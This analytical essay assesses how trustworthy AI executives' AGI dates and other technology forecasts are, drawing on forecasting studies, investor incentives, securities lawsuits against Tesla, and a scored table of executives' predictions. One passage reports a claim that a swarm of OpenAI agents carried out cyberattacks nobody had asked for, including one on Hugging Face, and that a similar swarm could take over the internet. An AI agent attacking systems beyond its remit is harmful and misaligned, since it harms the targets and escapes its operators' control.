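Self-driving cars were more like the ten unrelated companies. The median date among the seven claims by Musk's rivals was the end of 2019, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The field was therefore about ten months behind the typical promise, although the median builder took at least twice as long as it had allowed. This comparison is rough because the seven milestones weren't identical. Fusion looks more like the companies waiting for the battery. Every fusion company needs a machine that produces more electricity than it uses, and none of the dozens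 of companies has built one yet.

The leading AI companies train similar kinds of models on similar chips. If their shared approach stopped working, all of them would be delayed, so ten companies probably amount to far fewer than ten independent attempts.

### How accurate field-wide forecasts have been

Researchers who check old technology forecasts haven't found that events consistently happen later than predicted, as they do in builders' own projects. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts put events too late as often as too early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

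Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual date of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

Carie Mullins, a co-author of the earlier study, later led a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to spacecraft. These also seemed equally likely to be early or late. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones, which conflicts with the sharp drop in accuracy in the earlier study.

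The balance between early and late forecasts is less reassuring than it seems, because timing error can be measured only for events that have happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 187 were for events that hadn't. Most of those are still open claims, and leaving them out makes the forecasters look better, just as it would builders. Some of the others predicted quantities, such as economic growth in a given year, which can be wrong without being early. The analysis also dropped twelve events that came more than 23 years after the predicted date.

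Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single exercise at the RAND Corporation in 1964. The experts were too pessimistic about what was possible soon and too optimistic about much of the rest. On average, the 19 predicted events that happened came six years sooner than the experts expected, but another 39 hadn't happened at all.

Only 17% of those expert forecasts succeeded, against 21% for the random guesses that Mullins used as a comparison. The gap could be due to chance, but it hardly supports the study's conclusion that every method beats guessing. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the comparison with random guesses unconvincing, though he commissioned the study. He also thinks old forecasts are often too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast gave 1972 to 1988 as the period when "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive, without specifying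 how accurate they would have to be.

Forecasts can score much higher under an easier rule. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020, most from reports and articles of the 1990s and some from a novel. Senior US Army scientists gave them an average mark of 0.76 out of 1. But a prediction counted as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had arrived. The marks therefore show that the forecasters were good at predicting what would exist, but are little evidence of how well they predicted the timing.

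| Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | About 38% |
| Fye and colleagues, over 10 years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Mullins, technology only, 10 years or more | The same | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti, 20 to 30 years ahead | Exists anywhere by 2020 | 0.76 average mark |

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most. Kott and Perconti found an average mark of 0.87 for technologies that gather and process information, and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to judge a 1967 list of a hundred innovations that its compilers considered "very likely" by 2000. The panel approved fewer than half overall but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright explains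 that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. AI also has measured trends, but AGI does not correspond to a point on any of them.

Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record even though they are about the whole field. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when it would arrive, some made in the 1950s and 1960s. More than a third said it was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but later accepted that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet.

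One reason may be that optimists tend to join the field. Unlike the planning fallacy, this bias affects forecasts for the whole field as much as researchers' forecasts for their own projects, because someone who became a researcher expecting AGI soon will expect it soon no matter who builds it. AI Impacts found a gap of two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, and suggests that the bias is probably no larger than that.

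### When forecasters expected too little

Recent forecasts of AI's test scores, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's progress on four tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Progress on making image recognition harder to fool, however, was slower than they expected.

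In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and the AI specialists' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025, so the stretch factors are about 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.4 for the specialists, who were closer to the work and less wrong.

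These forecasters resemble the observers in the 1994 experiment, who also predicted other people's work and gave dates that were too late. But the cause may be different. The observers distrusted someone else's plans, whereas the forecasters probably relied on years of slow progress and didn't expect it to speed up.

A test score is also a much easier target than AGI. The questions are fixed, companies can see when they are improving, and a model can win a mathematics medal without being able to run a warehouse. Forecasters whose dates for the Olympiad were ten years too late could still be too early about AGI. But their mistake shows that choosing a later date for a whole field isn't automatically more cautious.

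### Which statements by AI executives are plans

Sorting the executives' statements by whose success would make them true gives this:

| Speaker | Statement | Whose success counts |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI before the end of 2026 | OpenAI's |
| Chen | OpenAI is about 80% of the way to AGI | OpenAI's, with no date |
| Hassabis | AGI within two to three years | Anyone's |
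| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, two to three years from January 2025 | Anyone's |
| Legg | AGI in twenty years, said in 2010 | Anyone's |

Altman's date is a plan, so the experiments on people's predictions about their own tasks apply to it directly. Legg's date is the least like a plan, because he gave it in the year he co-founded DeepMind, when the company had hardly begun its work.

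Hassabis's and Amodei's dates are harder to classify as forecasts for the field or for a single company. Each man runs a company that could plausibly be first and knows its plans far better than its rivals', so his date for the field may largely be a date for his own laboratory. If only three companies have a serious chance, the airliner example gives a stretch factor of 1.6 for the first to finish, compared with 2.1 for a single company. By that reasoning, their dates need some correction, but less than Altman's.

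An interviewer could learn more by asking Hassabis when AGI would arrive if Google DeepMind closed tomorrow. His current date would be a forecast for the field if the answer differed from it by only a few months, and mostly a plan if it differed by five years.

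## What early dates earn builders, and what missing them costs

In April 2019, two days after Musk promised investors a million robotaxis, Tesla reported a quarterly loss of $702 million. Eight days later it began selling new shares and bonds, which raised about $2.7 billion. CNBC reported that on a call about the sale, Musk told investors self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company, roughly twelve times its value at the time. Nobody can show how much of the money came in because of the robotaxi promise, but Tesla clearly needed investors to think about 2020 rather than the quarter that had just ended.

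### What an early date brings in

Investors pay more for a product that will arrive sooner. If a company will be worth V once its product works, and investors want a yearly return of r, then

value today = V ÷ (1 + r)^(years until it works)

Suppose a company's product will be worth $100 billion when it arrives, and investors discount future value by 20% a year. An investor who expects the product in ten years should pay up to about $16 billion for the company, and one who expects it in three years should pay up to about $58 billion. The sums in AI are much larger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, about the yearly output of the United States, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Whether that market opens in 2028 or 2045 matters a great deal to a buyer of those shares.

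Customers sometimes pay early too. Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving" in October 2016, years before it had self-driving software, for $3,000 on top of a $5,000 driver-assistance package. By late 2022 it was charging $15,000. A buyer who keeps a car for eight years gets seven years of use from the software if it arrives after one year and none if it arrives after ten.

An early date also helps companies hire and keep staff. Many start-up employees are paid partly in shares, so they have the same reason as investors to care when the product will work. Karpf says that rival companies offer top AI engineers eight or nine figures, so anything else that persuades them to stay is worth a lot of money.

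### Promotion or sincere optimism

A builder can gain all this while believing every word. To show strategic misrepresentation, one needs evidence about what the speaker really expected.

In the 1980s the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed planners, engineers and consultants who had worked on American public transport projects. Many told him that their superiors had sent forecasts back until the numbers favoured the project. Wachs thought this was easy to get away with, because whoever pays for a forecast usually wants the project, and nobody can check the numbers until it is built.

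In their 2002 study of transport costs, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues inferred deception from the pattern of errors, without confessions from planners. They argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners learned, but planners had underestimated costs by about as much for seventy years. This suggests deception, but it is weaker evidence than Wachs's interviews, because people with nothing to sell can also fail to learn, as the students did who kept predicting that they would finish their essays early.

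Flyvbjerg also points out that the projects that look best on paper get funded, which can produce early dates even if nobody lies. Suppose three start-ups want to build the same battery, which will take seven years, and their honest estimates are four, seven and ten. If an investor backs the one that said four, the only date anyone hears about is three years too early.

The most direct way to check a particular builder's sincerity is to compare public statements with private ones. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. That March, according to a California regulator's notes of a call, a Tesla engineer said that a tweet by Musk didn't match "engineering reality" and that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. Someone who extrapolates too eagerly could still be sincere, though,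 and the notes don't record what Musk thought.

How builders invest their own money is hard to interpret. Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021, so he probably believed in it, but the stake also gave him a reason to promote it. Musk sold about $39 billion of Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022, but he had a large tax bill and was buying Twitter, so the sales don't necessarily show that he doubted Tesla. In September 2025 he bought about $1 billion of its shares.

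Finally, readers can check whether an executive's date changes when missing it would cost money. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that gives Musk ten years to reach several targets, one of which is a million robotaxis in service. He had once publicly predicted the same number within about a year. The ten years isn't his forecast, since anyone negotiating their own bonus would want an easy target, but it shows that a contract deadline can be much later than a public prediction.

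### Amodei's call to slow down

The hardest recent case to interpret is an executive who asked for slower progress. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet, a forecast that can't be scored because he said only that it "could" happen. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

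On one reading, this is strong evidence against a purely promotional motive, because companies that sell fast progress don't normally ask governments to help slow it down. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* explained that the essay might lead the company's bankers to lower the price or postpone the sale. Amodei's follow-up on 30 November announced a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical staff towards safety work.

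The warnings can also be read as promotion, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department: "It is called 'existential risk.'" Karpf, more cautiously, thinks Amodei means what he writes, but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic because the government would make its rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", though OpenAI hadn't been expected to list before 2027 anyway. Anthropic listed in November.

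Executives give up little by making promises, so the best evidence of their sincerity is a sacrifice that an insincere executive would not have made. By that standard, the November measures are some evidence of sincerity, though perhaps not much. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The delay to pretraining didn't obviously hurt the company either. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported, citing the Financial Times, that the shares were up 8% at $99 as the news came out, against an offer price of $83. One day's movement can have many causes, but investors plainly weren't abandoning the company.

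Karpf's view, that the concern is genuine and that commercial ambition usually wins, fits these facts better than either extreme. But sincerity doesn't make Amodei's dates more accurate, because a person who fears what AI will do within a year can be as wrong about the timing as a salesman.

### What American investors have to prove

Investors who lose money after a missed date can sue under American securities law, mainly Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. To win, they need to show that:

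1. The company or its executive made a statement that was false or misleading at the time. Later events aren't enough.
2. The speaker intended to deceive, or was so reckless that it amounts to the same thing. Lawyers call this *scienter*.
3. The statement mattered to reasonable investors, and they relied on it and lost money because of it.

Since 1995, investors' first complaint has also had to include specific facts that support a "strong inference" of intent. Investors normally can't demand the company's internal documents until a judge has accepted that complaint, so they need good evidence of what an executive privately believed before they can get those documents. This is why so many suits about dates end early.

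Three further rules protect predictions in particular. Under the *safe harbour*, which Congress created in the same 1995 law, a public company isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without adequate warnings, the company is still protected unless investors show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats either condition as enough, so a date with good warnings can be protected even if the speaker didn't believe it.

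*Puffery* is optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as a claim to be making great progress. Under Omnicare, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an honestly held opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

The safe harbour doesn't cover private companies or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. OpenAI is private, so Altman's date for AGI isn't protected. He hardly needs the protection, because his claim is about what he himself would consider AGI, which is almost entirely a matter of opinion.

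### Two suits over Tesla's dates

In 2017 Tesla said it planned to be making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. It reached that rate at the end of June 2018, six months late, which is a stretch factor of about 1.8 counting from May 2017. Investors sued in Wochos v. Tesla. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2018, writing that "[f]ederal securities laws do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

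The Ninth Circuit ruled for Tesla and against the investors in January 2021, even though factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that the safe harbour covered the goal even where it rested on assumptions about the present, and that the employees' doubts didn't show that Musk shared them. An executive who overrules his engineers is therefore in a better legal position than one who shares their doubts but says otherwise in public.

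The second suit covered Musk's statements about self-driving from 2019 to 2023, including eight about timing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the suit's dismissal in December 2025 (*Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*). The judges found that at least four of the eight were clearly opinions, and that the investors hadn't set out facts showing that Musk didn't honestly believe them. The California regulator's notes didn't help the investors, because some came after the statements in question and Tesla had never told the regulator that the dates were impossible.

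The investors also had to show a motive, and they argued that Musk needed to keep Tesla's share price up to buy Twitter (Eslinger 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges replied that he had sold his shares after the bad news was out, and that needing cash for Twitter was an innocent reason to sell. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned also counted in its favour.

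The judges decided only that the complaint didn't contain enough to suggest Musk was insincere, so their decision doesn't show what he believed. They didn't rely on the safe harbour, and the decision isn't a precedent. In January 2026 the same panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

Two other cases continued into 2026. Investors sued in Texas in August 2025, after people filmed cars in the new Austin taxi service breaking traffic rules. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss an investor suit over its self-driving goals, arguing that it had already beaten "nearly identical allegations" in California (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). Texas courts don't have to follow rulings from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

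Customers brought the other case. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco let Californians who had bought the self-driving package sue as a group. They are suing under state consumer law, which doesn't require them to prove intent. Part of their complaint concerns a claim Tesla made about the present, that their cars already contained all the hardware they needed. Mealey's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026) describes Tesla's appeal, in which the company argues that the buyers haven't shown they saw the statements.

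### Statements about the present

Regulators and prosecutors have done much better when a builder misdescribed something that already existed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its cars with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says that the cars couldn't drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't, so the ruling didn't depend on Tesla missing a date. The punishment was light. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the department gave Tesla time to change its wording instead. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and kept both licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

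A jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, of fraud in 2022. In 2018 Nikola had published a video that appeared to show its truck driving along a road, but the truck couldn't move under its own power and the company had let it roll down a hill. Milton had also told investors that Nikola was already making cheap hydrogen. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before he had served any of the sentence. The pardon also ended prosecutors' request for a court order making him pay shareholders about $680 million.

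Elizabeth Holmes, by contrast, was sentenced to more than eleven years in prison. Her company, Theranos, claimed that its machine could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood, when it was doing most of them on other companies' equipment. Theranos also told investors to expect over $100 million of revenue in 2014 but took in little more than $100,000, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The SEC could treat that projection as part of the fraud because Holmes knew how little business the company had.

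Musk's worst trouble with the SEC came from a claim about the present, not a prediction. In August 2018 he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's shareholders. The funding was not secured, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Investors also sued over the tweet, but a jury cleared him.

Lawsuits about AI are following a similar pattern. In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) count seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. These are still a small share of the roughly 200 securities suits that investors bring in a typical year. Many of the AI suits accuse companies of overstating what their AI can already do.

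Precise language can make a company easier to sue. In a case against General Motors over its robotaxi company Cruise, a judge threw out the claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but let those about "Level 4 autonomy" go ahead, because it was hard to tell that early in the case whether the cars met the engineering definition. The software company GitLab won its case partly because it had written "we believe" and "we think". Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond by describing their AI in broader terms. That would be prudent, but it would leave outsiders with fewer claims to score.

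| Statement | Example | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, about the present | Nikola's truck drives | High |
| Technical, about the present | Cruise's cars are Level 4 | Moderate |
| A product label | "Autopilot" | Moderate, with light penalties so far |
| A date with warnings attached | 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 | Low |
| A date given as an opinion | Altman's date for AGI | Very low |
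| No date or no milestone | OpenAI is about 80% of the way to AGI | Very low |

An executive takes a real risk by claiming that a system already does something it can't, but almost none by predicting that it will in two years, unless somebody finds a record of him saying privately that it won't. AGI dates are predictions of this kind, so they are among the safest claims in the table.

### What the share price does

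Missing a date can lower a company's market value even when courts impose no penalty. In a 1997 study of 101 companies that had announced delays to new products, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found that the news cut market value by just over 5% on average. In November 2017, Tesla's shares fell by nearly 7% in a day after the company postponed its Model 3 target by a few months.

In both cases, the dates were near and people already expected the product. Musk's self-driving dates had a very different effect. Tesla was worth about $42 billion when he promised a million robotaxis and roughly $1.5 trillion at the end of 2025, when it had a few dozen. Selling far more cars explains some of that rise, and the shares might have risen even higher if the robotaxis had come on time. Still, investors had watched him miss the same target for six years without marking the company down for it in any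 lasting way. When the Austin service opened with a monitor in every car, the shares rose about 8% the next trading day.

When investors do lose patience, the loss often falls on someone other than the executive who gave the date. An executive who gives a date five years away has a fair chance of being in another job when it arrives. Mark Fields promised Ford's driverless cars for 2021, but Ford had replaced him by May 2017. His successors wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI in 2022.

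### Contracts that name a date

A contract can make builders pay for missing a date, which neither courts nor shareholders do reliably. Helion's 2023 agreement to supply Microsoft with fusion power includes financial penalties if Helion doesn't deliver, according to Scientific American. The agreement's milestone of 50 megawatts is also far easier to judge than "net electricity", because a meter can measure it.

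Whether the penalties make Helion's date more believable depends on their size, and the companies haven't published it. A builder that cares only about money gains from giving an early date if

G > q × C

where G is what the early date brings in, q is the chance of missing it and C is the cost of missing it. Suppose the date attracts $200 million of investment and the builder privately thinks it has an 80% chance of being late. Only a penalty above $250 million would put it off. If the builder doesn't have to pay for five years, and values money today at 15% a year, the penalty would need to be about $500 million. A start-up that runs out of money may never pay at all.

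Helion didn't make its date noticeably more cautious when it signed Microsoft as a customer, so either it believed the date or the penalties were small compared with the value of the publicity. Its public statements about 2028 have since grown vaguer, as one would expect if the company now thinks it may be late. When Helion's investors put in $500 million in 2021, they protected themselves by promising a further $1.7 billion only if the company reached certain milestones, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the date.

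Penalties are better at discouraging dates a builder knows are wrong than dates it believes. The builders of Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor, led by the French company Areva, agreed to a fixed price, which gave them a strong reason to be realistic about the schedule, but they took four times as long as planned. In 2018 they agreed to pay the Finnish owner €450 million, and the owner waited another five years for the reactor's electricity.

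No AI company is known to have signed anything similar for AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft came closest in October 2025, when they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on that milestone. The agreement didn't oblige OpenAI to reach AGI by any particular year.

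## Short-range predictions by AI executives since 2019, scored

Most of the AGI dates that AI executives have given are still in the future, but many of their predictions about the next year or two can now be checked. These have been more accurate than the self-driving companies' predictions were, though several of the successes depend on the AI companies' own measurements.

### Fourteen claims

The table counts open claims up to early December 2026.

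| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Open | Above 1.2 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, March 2021 | Within five years, programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Met, March 2023 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | End of 2024 | Met, August 2023, as a yearly rate | 0.3 |
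| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI, June 2023 | Chatbots' made-up facts "largely eliminated by 2025" | End of 2025 | Open | Above 1.3 |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Open | Above 1.5 |
| Mira Murati, OpenAI, June 2024 | "PhD intelligence for specific tasks" in a year and a half | December 2025 | Met, September 2024 | 0.2 |
| Musk, July 2024 | His company's Grok 3 model at "end of year" | End of 2024 | Late, February 2025 | 1.3 |
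| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Not scored | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | AI that can "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | Met in a weaker form, November 2025 | 0.9 |
| Kevin Weil, OpenAI, January 2025 | ChatGPT "doing things in the real world for you" | End of 2025 | Met in a weaker form, July 2025 | 0.5 |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | An AI-designed drug in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Late | Above 1.0 |
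| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Late | Above 2.4 |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met, April 2026, arguably sooner | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | 0.9 |

Some of these forecasts were too cautious. Three months after Murati's prediction, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 78% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against about 70% for people with doctorates in the subject. Exam questions are a small part of what scientists do, but her prediction covered only "specific tasks". OpenAI's revenue forecast, which comes from press reports of a pitch to investors, was far too low, even though companies raising money have an incentive to forecast high.

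Zuckerberg's claim is harder to score because there is no test for whether an AI can do a mid-level engineer's job. In late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). So by late November 2025 at least one senior engineer was delegating all his coding to AI. But he was still directing the work, and Zuckerberg had said that Meta, as well as its rivals, would have such a system.

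The evidence for "novel insights" is also open to argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which AI agents worked on an unsolved safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A sceptic could reject this as too narrow, though an enthusiast could reply that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to multiply certain small matrices in May 2025, a month before Altman made his prediction.

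The table omits one older set of predictions because it rests on Amodei's memory. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars, help with coding and talk like people within five years. That largely came true. But like Wilbur Wright, he was describing his prediction after the fact, and in a later interview he said that in 2019 he had put the odds at about 50/50.

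Since the table deliberately includes both hits and misses, its overall success rate doesn't show how often executives are right.

### How much code AI writes

At the same event, on 10 March 2025, Amodei said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He didn't say whose code, and whether the prediction came true depends heavily on that.

He had been talking about programming in general, so he probably meant everyone's code. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is poor evidence for an exact share, but 25% is far enough from 90% that the estimate doesn't need to be precise.

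A kinder reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tested that reading. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared software, and 90% on a minority of teams. Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the company's share closer to 90%. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders can't fully check these numbers.

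Anthropic later published its own count, in which Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had been saying 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, partly because some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated automatically by other software. If Claude wrote 81% of the lines and such software wrote 10%, Claude would have written 81 of every 90 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 90%.

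| Whose code counts | Best evidence | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | 20–25% of code in use, autumn 2025 | Above 2.4 |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Probably above 2.4 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, scripts included | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | About 1.2 |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% by October 2025 | At most 1.2 |

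The first row follows from the second, because if one of the heaviest users of AI had only just passed 80% in May 2026, the whole software industry can't have been at 90%. But Amodei's prediction was already true of some companies when he made it. The investor Garry Tan said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the start-ups in Y Combinator's winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

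Amodei's account of his own record has varied. In September 2025 he put the share of code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". The following month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the first part. In February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said it had happened "at least at some places". Redwood objected less to the aggressive forecast than to his failure to admit clearly that it was wrong. It also praised him for predicting something people could check, and worried that its criticism would discourage executives from making such predictions.

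The forecast wasn't terrible. Redwood interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. The post's author reckons he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, which means he would have given the true outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did.

Even a correct 90% would mean less than it seems to. If an engineer spends a share p of the working week writing code, and AI makes that part s times faster, then

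overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If an engineer spent, say, 40% of the week on code and began doing it ten times faster, they would get only about 1.6 times as much done, because meetings, design and checking would take as long as before. Redwood guessed that the real gain with AI writing 90% of the code would be less than double, whereas Amodei told Benioff that teams were about ten times as productive. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

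### OpenAI's research intern

In late October 2025 Altman hosted a livestream about OpenAI's plan to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). He wrote on X that the intern would be "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". Under the scoring rules, that makes it a goal rather than a forecast, and giving it a stretch factor is generous.

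On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't mention the number of chips. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

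Much of the evidence shows how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and agents across the research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. For example, a researcher could run three agents all day and discard most of the results.

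The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention, and a few days of work is several times longer than those tasks.

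| What an "intern" has to do | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out well-defined tasks while people steer | OpenAI's usage and success figures | Met, 0.9 |
| Finish a few days' work with nobody stepping in | Most successful tasks of 4–8 hours needed help | Not shown |
| Run on hundreds of thousands of chips | Not part of OpenAI's later definition | Unknown |

OpenAI's definition is defensible, because a human intern with a three-day task would also ask for help. The company also warned that its measurements were preliminary and that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down at the same time, which makes it harder to dismiss the announcement as pure promotion. Still, OpenAI's figures don't show how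 often an agent completes a three-day task alone, which is what most people would want to know about its 2028 goal of a full AI researcher.

### Claims hedged with "may"

Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. The "may" makes this impossible to score, but readers took it as a firm prediction. The computer scientist Newport called it bold in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and concluded that it hadn't come true. He described ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for doing tasks on the web, spending fourteen minutes trying to pick an option from a drop-down menu. That product is also why Weil's claim counts as met only in a weaker form.

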